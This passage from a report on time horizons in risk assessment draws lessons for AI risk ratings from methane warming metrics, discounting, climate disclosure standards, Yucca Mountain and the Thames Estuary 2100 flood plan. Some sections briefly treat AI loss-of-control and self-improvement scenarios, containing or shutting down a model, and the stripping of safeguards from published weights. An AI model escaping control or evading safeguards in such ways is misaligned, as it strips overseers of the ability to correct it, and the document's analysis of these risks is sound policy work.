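The value falls because methane does most of its warming early. With a lifetime of 11.8 years, methane does 82% of its direct warming in the first 20 years (1 − e^(−20/11.8) = 0.82) and practically all of it within 100. Carbon dioxide continues to trap heat, so the denominator keeps growing after the numerator has nearly stopped.

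Suppose a company can either stop a leak of one tonne of methane or, for the same money, avoid 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years the leak is equivalent to 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the company should fix it. Over 100 years it is equivalent to 29.8 tonnes, so the company should avoid the carbon dioxide instead.

When the IPCC introduced the three windows in 1990, it called them "candidates for discussion" and warned against giving them any special significance. It thought a window of 100 years or more might suit studies of sea-level rise, and one of a few decades might suit short-term effects. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Methodologies to calculate the contributions of different gases to climate change* (1993), a note for diplomats preparing to implement the UN climate treaty, still listed the choice of window as an open question. But the committee's secretariat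 added that policymakers would "soon need agreed reference values that are simple to use", and the note's table gave values only for 100 years.

Governments had a strong reason to want a single number. *Making climate change negotiable* (Skodvin, 1999) argues that treating greenhouse gases as interchangeable let countries agree to reduce them without committing to cut carbon dioxide, which would have affected the core of their economies. Governments endorsed the index almost at once, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 adopted the 100-year version. The choice of time window affected some countries far more than others. New Zealand emits a lot of methane, and its total emissions as calculated with the index fall by 70% if the window changes from 20 years to 500.

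Hardly anyone has given a scientific reason for choosing 100 years. Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, suggest that it may have been chosen partly because it was the middle of the three horizons. One of the few justifications they found was a remark in an early assessment that 100 years seemed to balance the other two. The IPCC later acknowledged that there was no scientific argument for preferring it.

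The 100-year horizon then became so familiar that people rarely stated it. Gillenwater's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* (2010) tells practitioners that "you will hardly ever see the time period cited". Scientists have revised methane's 100-year global warming potential several times since 1996, from 21 to between 28 and 30, and negotiators have argued over which revision to use. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules allow newer values, but only 100-year ones.

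### One number or two

*Unmask Temporal Trade-Offs in Climate Policy Debates* (Ocko, Hamburg and colleagues, 2017) proposes always reporting the 20-year and 100-year values together, as doctors do with the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. This would make it harder to pick a time horizon because it gives the answer one wants. Opponents of shale gas have tended to quote the 20-year value, which makes leaking methane look worse, while supporters have tended to quote the 100-year value. RMI, an energy research organisation, also recommends reporting both, and notes that New York State had begun to use the 20-year value.

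Rating methane by its warming over 20 years instead of 100 could backfire. Under the 100-year value, a country that emits an extra billion tonnes of carbon dioxide must offset it by cutting 33.6 million tonnes of methane. Under the 20-year value, Skeptical Science's *Using a 20-year period for comparing methane to CO2* points out, it needs to cut only 12.1 million, because each tonne of methane counts for more. The cooling from that smaller cut fades, while the warming from the carbon dioxide stays.

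Some errors remain whichever window people choose. Methane from a herd of cattle that stays the same size mostly replaces earlier methane that is breaking down, so it adds little further warming, whereas a new herd adds a lot. According to the IPCC, the 100-year value overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four over 20 years, but understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five over its first 20 years. For such reasons the IPCC recommends no particular measure and says the choice depends on what the measure is for.

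In *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons*, Abernethy and Jackson (2021) start from a temperature goal, look at scenarios that achieve it, and calculate the time horizon that fits those scenarios. People can still disagree about the goal, but they no longer have to choose a number of years arbitrarily.

The choice of window may also affect policy less than the values suggest. Sarofim and Giordano describe a modelling study in which the cost of meeting a climate target for 2100 differed by no more than 4% between the 20-year and 100-year values, though the 500-year value raised it by 18%. In other models, most ways of cutting methane are either so cheap that a moderate carbon price makes them worthwhile under any window, or so expensive that it never does. However, the first study's own horizon ended in 2100, so it counted little of the long-term benefit from cuts made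 late in the century.

AI assessors could adopt the paired figures straight away, and they could test whether a different horizon would change any decision before arguing about which is right. Anyone who prefers a period other than 100 years can recalculate methane's value from the same decay curves, with an uncertainty of roughly a third either way, but nobody has such a curve for AI. An assessor who extends a rating from one year to ten also has to assume a different level of capability, so the two figures in an AI pair would rest on evidence of very different quality.

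### Discounting as a hidden horizon

Economists often avoid a fixed cut-off and count later harm for less instead. This is called discounting. If damage D happens in t years and the discount rate is r, its value today is

$$\text{Present value} = \frac{D}{(1+r)^t}.$$

At a discount rate of 5.5% a year, $1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about $4,700 today, so it will hardly affect a decision even though the analysis includes it.

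A discount rate therefore works like a soft horizon. For a harm that does the same amount of damage every year forever, the last column of the table shows how many years it takes to reach 90% of the total present value.

| Discount rate | Present value of $1 million of damage in 100 years | Years that contain 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $249,000 | 166 |
| 3.3% | $38,900 | 71 |
| 5.5% | $4,700 | 43 |
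| 12.6% | $7 | 19 |

Two of these rates come from Sarofim and Giordano, who calculated the discount rates that would value methane relative to carbon dioxide the same way the standard windows do. The 100-year window matches a rate of about 3.3%, within the range economists often use for climate change. The 20-year window matches 12.6%, far above that range. Their calculation assumes that damage rises with the square of the temperature change and with the size of the economy.

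Growing damage lengthens the soft horizon. At a 3% discount rate, a harm that stays the same every year reaches 90% of its total discounted value in 78 years. In Sarofim and Giordano's calculation, the damage from a release of carbon dioxide takes 157 years to reach 90%, because the economy it harms keeps growing.

The main dispute about the rate is between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Both start from a rule that the economist Frank Ramsey developed in the 1920s:

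$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

Here ρ is how much less we care about people's welfare merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In his 2006 review for the British government, Stern used 0.1% for ρ, 1 for θ and about 1.3% for g, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus, writing soon afterwards, used 1.5% for ρ, 2 for θ and about 2% for g, which gives 5.5%. Damage a century away counts about 53 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

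Stern argues on ethical grounds that people should not count for less because they are born later, and he includes the 0.1% only because humanity might not survive to see the damage. Nordhaus replies that the rate should match the returns people earn and expect on investments. If a government spends money on a climate project that returns 1.4% when it could have earned 5.5% elsewhere, it leaves future people poorer than they could have been. That argument is strong, but it is weaker when nobody has arranged for the money to reach the people who suffer the damage.

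The dispute over discount rates matters less for most AI ratings than for climate policy. Over ten years, the two rates give present values that differ by a factor of only about 1.5. In the earlier example of a growing hazard, changing the assumed growth pattern raised the ten-year risk from 6% to 77%, so an assessor would do better to spend time estimating the hazard than choosing a discount rate.

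Human extinction is an exception to the discounting rule for two reasons. First, the growth term only makes sense if future people exist and are richer. Second, Stern's 0.1% is itself an annual chance of extinction, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century. An assessor who estimates the chance of extinction from AI separately and also applies this discount counts part of the same danger twice.

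### Carney's argument and the disclosure rules

A discount rate can only reduce the weight of harms that are included in the calculation. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, argued in a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London that the people with the power to prevent climate damage had no reason to include it (*Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, Carney, 2015). He said the worst damage would come beyond the business cycle, the political cycle and the mandates of central banks, which look about two years ahead for monetary policy and about a decade ahead for financial stability. He warned that by the time climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, it might already be too late.

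A short horizon can be sensible for one party and harmful to another. Carney thought insurers' short-term policies left them well placed to handle storms and floods in the near future, because an insurer can raise its prices or withdraw when a policy ends. But householders had committed to their houses. In extreme cases in the Caribbean, those who could no longer get private cover also lost access to mortgages, house values collapsed and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods.

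AI companies that reissue their ratings every few months are similar to the insurers. A hospital that has reorganised its wards around a model is more like the householder, and a revised rating may come too late to help it much.

Carney's timing applies less well to AI, because he was worried about damage decades away. If AI keeps improving at the faster of the two growth rates METR measured, then in less than two years it could do software projects that take a person a working year. That is within a single term for most governments. Some AI harms may therefore occur within decision-makers' usual horizons but before anyone has acted.

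He proposed that companies disclose their exposure to climate change, arguing that investors could then price it early and avoid a sudden collapse in values later. Nearly 400 disclosure schemes already existed, but he wanted something more consistent. The international Financial Stability Board, which he chaired, set up a task force that year. The task force asked companies to describe climate risks over the short, medium and long term, taking into account how long their assets would last.

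IFRS S2, the climate standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in June 2023, built on that work. A company using it must state the period over which each climate risk could affect the company. It must also define "short term", "medium term" and "long term", and explain how those definitions relate to the periods it uses for strategic planning. The standard sets no default lengths, so a supermarket and a mining company can define the terms differently.

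The European standards adopted the same year do set default time horizons. The short term is the company's financial reporting period, usually one year. The medium term runs from the end of that period to five years, and the long term is everything beyond five. A company can use other periods if the defaults would produce irrelevant information, but it has to say so. The defaults make companies easier to compare, but the long-term category doesn't distinguish a loss in year six from one in year sixty.

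Evidence on compliance comes mainly from the task force's voluntary scheme. Its 2023 review of more than 1,300 large companies found that 58% had made at least five of the eleven recommended disclosures for the 2022 financial year, up from 18% two years earlier. Only 4% had made all eleven. Companies were least likely to disclose how their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, the disclosure that most requires them to look far ahead. These figures count disclosures, so they can't show whether companies planned any differently as a result.

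The link between time horizons and planning is the part of IFRS S2 most worth borrowing for AI. If a developer signs a ten-year lease on a datacentre, it has some view of what it will be running there in year eight. A similar rule would require it to explain why its risk ratings cover a much shorter period. But the rule could produce empty answers, because a company can clearly define short, medium and long term and still have nothing useful to say about the long term.

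The slow pace would also be a problem. Nearly eight years passed between Carney's speech and IFRS S2, about as long as the time since OpenAI released GPT-2.

### Design life and records that go out of date

The task force's advice to consider how long assets last resembles a much older practice in engineering. Engineers give a structure a design life, the period for which it should stay usable with normal maintenance but no major repairs. European structural codes suggest 50 years for ordinary buildings and 100 for bridges.

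Design life is an activity period, and engineers choose it separately from the size of the event the structure must withstand. A drain with a 50-year life might have to handle a 1-in-100-year storm. Engineers estimate the size of that storm from past records, which works only if the future resembles the past, an assumption hydrologists call stationarity.

Houston's drains offered much less protection than their builders had believed, because the rainfall estimate was wrong. In 2018 the US weather agency NOAA revised its figures for Texas, raising the 24-hour rainfall with a 1% yearly chance in Houston from about 13 inches to 18. The revised figures put a 13-inch storm at about once every 25 years. The estimated chance of at least one such storm over a thirty-year mortgage rose from about 26% to about 70%.

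Climate change explains only part of that revision. NOAA also had decades of additional data, including the rain from Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and its method still treated the climate as stable. With only a few decades of records, it is very hard to tell whether the weather has changed or the estimate of what was always possible has improved.

Hydrologists disagree about whether to use models that allow the odds to change. Milly and colleagues called for such models in a 2008 article in *Science* that declared stationarity dead. Serinaldi and Kilsby replied in 2015 that it was "undead", arguing that a trend fitted to a short record can also be wrong and that a more complicated model may add more uncertainty than it removes. Both arguments have merit, which is one reason some planners now prefer defences they can raise later, as in London's plan for the Thames.

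An AI safeguard resembles those drains in that the load on it rises over time. Testers can measure how well a filter resists known attacks, but attackers learn new ones, so last year's test result is a bit like a rainfall table from before Harvey. When the flood record turns out to be wrong, engineers can recalculate because they have a reliable theory of how steel and concrete behave under a given load. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave under untested conditions, and they replace the model every few months.

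Design life suggests that assessors would do better to ask how long the system built around an AI model will stay in use. A company may retire a model after a year, while a bank's payment system built around it runs for twenty years with successor models swapped in. An assessor of that system should probably start with a twenty-year horizon.

### Yucca Mountain

The US government once set a 10,000-year time horizon for a nuclear waste site and had to replace it after losing in court. Congress had picked Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert, for burying the country's most radioactive waste. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required that, for 10,000 years after the site closed, a person living nearby receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from it, about a twentieth of what an American gets from natural sources.

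Logan and colleagues mention a 10,000-year assessment of the site as an example of analysts treating time explicitly. Stating the period was better than leaving it unstated, but did not make it the right one. The waste would sit in corrosion-resistant metal containers, and some would stay radioactive for far longer than 10,000 years. As the containers slowly failed, water would carry material out of the mountain, so the highest doses were likely to come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after closure.

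The EPA defended its 10,000-year limit on the grounds that it had used the same period for other nuclear waste and that calculations became too uncertain beyond it. But in 1992 Congress had required the agency to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which reported in 1995 that it saw no scientific basis for the limit. The Academy recommended assessing the peak risk, as long as the peak fell within the period for which the geology was stable enough to model, which it put at about a million years.

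In July 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the EPA's 10,000-year limit because it conflicted with the Academy's advice, which Congress had told the agency to follow. The court left it to the EPA to either write a new standard or ask Congress to change the law.

The EPA's 2008 rule kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem from then up to one million years. The Department of Energy calculated that the average dose would peak at about 0.2 millirem in the first period and about 2 millirem in the second. Extending the horizon raised the highest expected dose about tenfold, but it was still far below both limits. The government abandoned the project soon afterwards and has never buried any waste there.

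The short limit had a flaw that also applies to AI. Under a 10,000-year rule, a container that fails in year 11,000 scores as well as one that never fails. Similarly, if a company publishes a model's weights with protections that take skilled users eight months to remove, a six-month rating would count those protections as a complete success. An assessor can guard against this by asking whether each safeguard prevents a harm or only delays it, and by looking past the end of the period for those that only delay it.

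The Academy's method for choosing a horizon is also useful. The Academy asked when the harm would be greatest and how far ahead the model could be trusted. For Yucca Mountain, the model could be trusted beyond the time of greatest harm, so one calculation could cover both. For AI, the greatest harm is likely to come after the point where forecasts can be trusted, so no calculation would cover it. The capability forecasts in this report diverge within months, while the greatest harm could be years away.

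The EPA could require a million-year analysis only because it also told assessors what to hold constant. They had to allow for changes in geology, water and climate, but assume that society, human biology and technology would stay as they were when the government applied for its licence. This capability assumption is defensible for a nuclear waste repository, since nobody could guess how people will live in 500,000 years and the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on it. Someone assessing AI risk who held technology constant would leave out the main thing that changes the risk.

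## Adaptive planning when the future cannot be predicted

The rules for Yucca Mountain depended on a forecast of how rock, water and metal would behave. Planners call this approach "predict-then-act" because they forecast what will happen and then choose a plan that suits the forecast. A plan tailored to one future may do badly if the forecast is wrong. Since the early 2000s, some planners have preferred to "monitor and adapt". They start with steps that make sense in many possible futures, agree on what would make them change course, and watch for it.

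Adaptive planning lets planners consider a much longer period than they commit to. For example, a city can consider possible floods over the next century but commit to only ten years of work. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls policymaking long-term if events 30 or more years away significantly affect the choices people make now. By this definition, the distant future matters only where it changes what to do today, and planners can find out where it does without predicting it accurately.

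### Robust Decision Making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed their method, Robust Decision Making, at RAND to deal with deep uncertainty. An analyst lists the available actions, the uncertain factors that nobody controls and the ways to measure success, then builds a computer model that connects them. After that, the analyst repeats four steps:

1. Propose a strategy.
2. Run it through many simulated futures, from hundreds to millions.
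3. Find the futures in which it does much worse than some alternative.
4. Revise the strategy to cope with those futures, and run it again.

The usual measure in the third step is regret, the gap between how a strategy does in a given future and how the best available strategy would have done there. A robust strategy has fairly low regret in almost every future, even if it is not the best choice in any of them.

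Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this in a study of economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They began with fixed policies, named "Stay the Course", "Slight Speed-Up" and "Crash Effort", and found that no fixed policy was robust. Next they tried a policy with an environmental milestone, looked for its worst case and revised it. The final version, "Safety Valve", sets ten-year environmental milestones and adjusts policy every year to reach them, unless the cost gets too high. It did well against the alternatives in a wide range of futures under all four value systems they used to judge the results.

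Lempert and colleagues then asked RAND experts, acting as stakeholders, to invent surprises, and tested the policy against those too. The policy still failed in a few futures. The analysis ends by describing them, so that a government adopting the policy would know the conditions under which it could fail. This was a demonstration on a simplified model, and they make no policy recommendations from it.

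A made-up example shows how the steps might work for AI. Suppose a government wants to protect hospitals against attacks by future AI systems but doesn't know how fast AI will improve. The numbers are total losses, which include the cost of preparing and the damage from attacks.

| Plan | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress | Sudden jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
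| Build all defences now | 30 | 32 | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| Prepare now, build at a trigger | 6 | 25 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Build the slowest parts now, the rest at a trigger | 14 | 28 | 45 | 55 | 15 |

A government that planned for its best guess, medium progress, would wait, because waiting has the lowest loss in that column. If progress turned out to be fast, the government would lose 60 more than if it had built everything. The third plan copes well with the first three futures but fails in the fourth, where AI improves so suddenly that the trigger comes too late. The fourth plan revises the third to deal with that failure. Its loss is never more than 15 above the lowest in any column, though it is never the lowest itself.

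People can agree on that plan without agreeing on the odds. Suppose slow progress is as likely as medium progress, and fast progress is as likely as a sudden jump. The fourth plan then has the lowest expected loss if the combined chance of fast progress or a sudden jump is between about 22% and 50%. A minister who thinks that chance is 25% and an adviser who thinks it is 45% should therefore choose the same plan.

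The result depends on who chose the columns. If nobody had thought of a sudden jump, the third plan's largest regret would be 10 and the fourth plan's would be 12, so the revision would look like a waste of money. Running millions of futures only partly reduces this problem, because the computer varies only the factors that somebody put into the model. This is presumably why Lempert and colleagues asked people to suggest surprises after the computer had finished its search.

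### Tipping points, lead times and triggers

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a related method, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which focuses on the order in which to take measures and when to switch between them.

In this method, a tipping point is the condition at which a measure stops meeting its objective. For a flood wall, it might be 50 cm of sea-level rise, and its date depends on how fast the sea rises. Climate scientists use the same phrase for an abrupt change in nature, but here the wall can still be standing and just no longer be high enough. Planners often draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, where each line ends at a tipping point and stations mark where planners can change to another line.

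Because the next measure has a lead time, work on it must start before the current one reaches its tipping point. The trigger is the monitored value at which the work starts. If the monitored quantity x rises by r a year and the lead time is L years, the latest safe trigger is

$$x_{\text{trigger}} = x_{\text{tip}} - rL.$$

Suppose the wall will no longer meet its objective once the sea has risen 50 cm, a higher wall takes 15 years to plan and build, and the sea is rising by 8 mm a year. The sea will rise 12 cm during the work, so the trigger for starting is a rise of 38 cm, which is about 48 years away. If scientists then raise their estimate to 12 mm a year, the trigger falls to 32 cm and work has to start in about 27 years. The better forecast brings the start date forward by about two decades, but it doesn't change the next step or how high the new wall must be.

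When the rate is uncertain, a cautious planner uses the highest plausible one. The work may then start earlier than necessary, which for a wall usually means spending money too soon.

### How London plans for the Thames

London has the best-known plan of this kind. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, 330 km of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates protect the Thames Estuary. The largest is the Thames Barrier, which has been in operation since 1982 and closes to keep storm tides out of central London. Its builders expected it to last until 2030, but the agency now plans to keep it until 2070.

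The agency and its partners published the first Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that the planners faced deep uncertainty about future water levels, and that the works were expensive, long-lived and hard to reverse. They therefore prepared four packages of measures for different amounts of sea-level rise. According to Climate London (2021), the plan's alternative pathways can handle a rise of more than 4 metres. In the highest scenario in the official UK projections, the sea at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, rises 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The agency uses that scenario to set its deadlines and tests the plan against others.

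The height added in each stage is fixed. Downstream of the barrier, some walls need to be raised by 30 to 60 cm in the first stage and by a further 100 to 150 cm in the second. Upstream, some need to be raised by about 50 cm in each stage. When projections change, the agency changes the dates of the stages but not the heights.

Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the Environment Agency checks every five years how the estuary is changing and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten indicators it checks include sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. The first full update came out in 2023.

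| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences for the first time | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the future of the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream defences for the first time | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the new or upgraded barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The dates changed for different reasons. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) had already warned that the upstream defences might need raising sooner, because the agency was now using a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher baseline for ordinary spring tides. For the first downstream stage, a better estimate of the baseline suggested a later date. Deadlines can therefore change when estimates of present water levels are revised, as well as when projections are.

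The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brings the choice of a new or upgraded Thames Barrier forward by ten years to leave enough time for planning and approval. The new or upgraded barrier must still be working by 2070, and the forecast of when the old one will stop being good enough has not changed, so the lead time has in effect grown from 20 years to 30. Planners also now allow 10 to 15 years to prepare the downstream works, up from five.

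Until 2040 the agency keeps seven options open, from upgrading the existing barrier to building a new one further downstream with locks for ships. In 2012 it favoured two of them. The 2023 update found that the costs and benefits had moved closer together, so the agency stopped narrowing the list and will reassess all the options by 2030. Keeping them open takes work because land along the estuary is in great demand, and the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it picks one.

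Choosing a trigger is harder than it appears from the formula. The Environment Agency wants to keep the barrier's closures to an average of 50 a year, because more frequent closures would leave too little time for maintenance. Between 1982 and 2020, only three years had more than ten closures, but the winter storms of 2013–14 brought that year's total to 50. A trigger based on a single year would have gone off then, although by 2021 the agency had found no statistically significant upward trend. Averaging over many years would prevent such false alarms, but it would also delay the trigger when closures really were increasing.

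In August 2026, Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. The IET, a professional body for engineers, gives the reported cost as at least £20 billion. The warning hasn't changed the plan, but it may have come late. With a lead time of 30 years, the Environment Agency would have to choose by 2030 to have a new barrier working in 2060. To have one working in 2050, it would have needed to choose by 2020. Even with good data and regular reviews, adaptive planners can discover that a decision was due several years ago.

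### Triggers in AI company policies

AI developers already use a version of these triggers, known as "if-then commitments", under which a company will apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. The expiry conditions in Anthropic's reports contain only the "if" part, since they show when a rating no longer holds but not what happens next.

Like the Thames deadlines, an if-then commitment can be made without predicting a date, but it works only if the company acts when the condition is met. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that it will. Companies' published thresholds differ so much that outsiders can't compare them, and nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also made any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take verifiable measures. The Environment Agency has no rival that would gain by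 building lower flood walls, so it faces much less pressure to reinterpret a trigger once the water reaches it.

Disagreement about where a threshold lies can also stop people from acting together. Mengesha and colleagues note that this has already happened in climate negotiations, and it could easily happen with AI research. If governments had agreed to act once a company reached twice its historical pace, they could now argue about whether Anthropic had done so, and both sides could cite METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times.

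### Rating what governments can do

In their proposal for governments, Mengesha and colleagues ask which abilities a state would need across many possible AI crises, without judging which is most likely.

They first built a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. Within each class they asked three yes-or-no questions and looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether a few actors hold the capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself. They did this to avoid collecting many versions of the same story. They point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities drawn from them.

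The grid makes bias easier to see but does not remove it. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers took the most severe one, so the library leans towards severe crises. They also weighted every scenario equally, which avoids guessing probabilities. But adding three more cyber scenarios would then raise cyber defences in the ranking even if cyber attacks had become no more likely.

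Next, they defined each government capability as an action and a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For each scenario, a rater decides whether the crisis calls for that capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores how well the capability would work and how much harm it would do to others.

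The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. A full version with 28 scenarios would require 1,820 judgments, even with only one expert rating each combination. The results are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge.

With that warning, the pilot suggested that governments are least able to improvise in loss-of-control scenarios. The gap between how often a crisis called for a capability and how often a government could improvise it was 62% in those scenarios, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber attacks.

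The researchers then ranked the capabilities under several rules that a government might adopt, such as favouring those that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or those that have no substitute. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If this held up with more raters, a government could start with those two before deciding how much risk to accept. Two first steps that need few resources would be to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check which contacts with AI companies and allies already exist.

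However, the ranking was very different under one rule. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, containing deployment qualified in 32% of scenarios, the most of any capability, while mobilizing institutions qualified in 4%. Coordination is useful in almost every scenario, but it seldom stops a crisis by itself. A government that looked only for measures that help in every future might coordinate well but have no way to shut down a model.

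Another limitation, which Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method shows what a government should have but not when to invest in it. They recommend revisiting the library at signposts agreed in advance, because the old American scenarios, written in the mid-2000s, continued to shape plans long after the threats had changed.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a report on AI security incidents in September 2025, and RAND published an outline for responding to loss of control the next month. Mengesha and colleagues describe each as covering one kind of crisis in depth and leaving out the rest. In 2026 the UK government assessed all 23 of its general emergency-response capabilities and, for the first time, had people try to find flaws in the assessment. A 2026 Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19 found that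 people had built the response networks during each crisis instead of before it.

### RAND's advice on uncertain timelines

Sarma and colleagues come closer to supplying the missing triggers. In their RAND review, they advise governments to stop asking when artificial general intelligence will arrive and to prepare for a range of possible futures, as defence planners prepare for wars they consider unlikely. Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction. The advice is a judgement that nobody has tested in practice.

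One useful suggestion is to match each decision to the evidence that bears on it. Safety and security measures should respond to what models can do and whether that changes the balance between attackers and defenders. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs in the labour market. Investment in innovation can continue whatever people believe about timelines. A government that used one trigger for everything would probably act too late on safety and security or far too early on help for workers.

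Sarma and colleagues propose several triggers for revising assumptions about slow progress, including AI systems having substantially automated more than half of AI research. This threshold is hard to apply because it is unclear, for example, whether the work of a researcher who directs ten AI agents counts as automated. Partly for this reason, they recommend tracking several imperfect indicators at once. They also ask AI companies to agree on a standard way to measure automation inside their own laboratories.

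They add that annual assessments will be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. Some credible forecasters expect it within one to four years. Much of the recommended preparation might then come too late, which they regard as a reason to hurry.

### Sea level and AI progress compared

The sea at Southend rose about 15 cm between 1911 and 2018. The rate has increased to about 3.6 mm a year since 1990, so the water rises less than 2 cm between the agency's five-yearly checks. The length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 630-fold over the same interval, even at the slower of the two rates METR has measured.

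AI forecasts also diverge much faster than sea-level forecasts. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a University of Bristol and Met Office study that projects a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. The agency plans for 1.15 metres, which is two to three times as much, though the starting years may differ. Projections from the two AI growth rates differ by a factor of two to three after one year.

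Because AI task length grows by doubling, the trigger formula needs a different form. If the doubling time is d, then

$$x_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{x_{\text{tip}}}{2^{L/d}}.$$

Suppose existing defences stop being adequate once AI can complete projects that take a person a working year, or 50 weeks. The table shows the longest tasks AI can complete when work on a new safeguard has to start. The first lead time is roughly the time Anthropic needed to meet its goal for testing its weapons filters, and the second adds the 113-day lag between the models METR assessed and its review of them.

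| Time needed | Trigger at the slow rate | Trigger at the fast rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 months | 22 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 7.5 months, plus 113 days to assess the model | 15 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2 years, as for a new regulator | 4 weeks | half a week |

Recent models can already complete tasks that take about one week. At the fast rate, the trigger for any measure with a two-year lead time has therefore passed, and a government that wants such a regulator in time should already have started. The one-working-year threshold is only an assumption, and task length is a poor guide to harms such as manipulation, but the general result depends on neither. When a danger grows by doubling, each doubling time added to a measure's lead time halves the trigger, so slow measures need to begin while the danger still looks remote.

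Reviews would also have to be far more frequent. The Environment Agency gets six monitoring rounds within its 30-year lead time for the barrier. To get six within a safeguard's 7.5 months, an AI company would need a review about every five and a half weeks, but Anthropic's reports come every three to six months.

Sea level can surprise planners too. The Bristol study includes a worst case in which unstable ice sheets raise the sea around Britain by more than 15 metres by 2300, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 metres in its main projections. The Thames pathways were not designed for that, although London would probably have decades of warning. But a single AI release could push capability past both the trigger and the tipping point between two measurements. A government can't rely on a trigger for a harm that might arrive this way, and has to put at least the slowest-to-build parts of its defence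 in place beforehand, as in the fourth plan for the hospitals.

The most useful part of the Thames method for AI is tying each measure to a level of danger instead of a year. A company could decide today which safeguards must be working before any model can run month-long projects unsupervised. If it later expected faster progress, it would start the work earlier without reopening the decision. Estimating lead times honestly and spending money to keep options open would also work for AI, but reviewing the plan every five or ten years or waiting for a trend to become statistically clear would not.

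Keeping options open matters even more for a model's weights than for land along the Thames. If the Environment Agency lets somebody build on a site it later needs, it could still buy the site back at a high price, but a developer can't recall weights it has published. While a developer holds the weights back, outside researchers can't study the model as closely, and a competitor may publish something similar anyway. But a developer that waits six months for better evidence can still publish afterwards.

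## How an AI risk assessment can state and justify its horizon

An assessor can make the horizon of a risk rating clear with seven entries. Assessors already use each of them somewhere, but Anthropic's policy, the EU Code and California's SB 53 each omit at least one.

| Entry | What the assessor writes down | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| As-of date | The date of the models, safeguards and knowledge described | Anthropic's coverage date |
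| Activity period | The dates between which a harmful event counts | The UK's National Risk Register |
| Consequence window | How long after an event its harm still counts | Logan and colleagues |
| Capability assumption | What AI will be able to do, and by when | The EU Code's estimated date for the next risk tier |
| Assumed safeguards | Which protections the rating counts on | Anthropic's list of safeguards in place on the coverage date |
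| Expiry conditions | Observable changes that end the rating early | The thirteen claims in Anthropic's February 2026 report |
| Next review | A date | Anthropic's three-to-six-month cycle |

The last two entries, the expiry condition and the review date, work best together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends that assurance last only while its assumptions hold, and that it lapse automatically after a material change. But it warns that changes in an AI system's behaviour may be subtle or gradual. Such changes might not trigger an expiry condition, but an assessor could still notice them at a fixed review date.

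One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is to re-evaluate its models every three months or when performance has increased sixfold, whichever comes first. The policy doesn't specify which tasks it uses to measure performance. If it used METR's task length, a sixfold increase would take about nine months even at the fast rate, so the three-month date would come first unless capability suddenly jumped.

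An assessor should also justify the period chosen. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, quoted in PwC's *Tackling the viability statement*, directors should explain what period they used to assess their company's prospects and why they consider it appropriate. An AI company could do the same for its risk assessment in a paragraph.

The recommendation to put all seven entries in one statement is an inference from the problems that arise when one is missing. The following rule for the activity period is also an inference, although part of it comes from climate adaptation.

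### A minimum activity period

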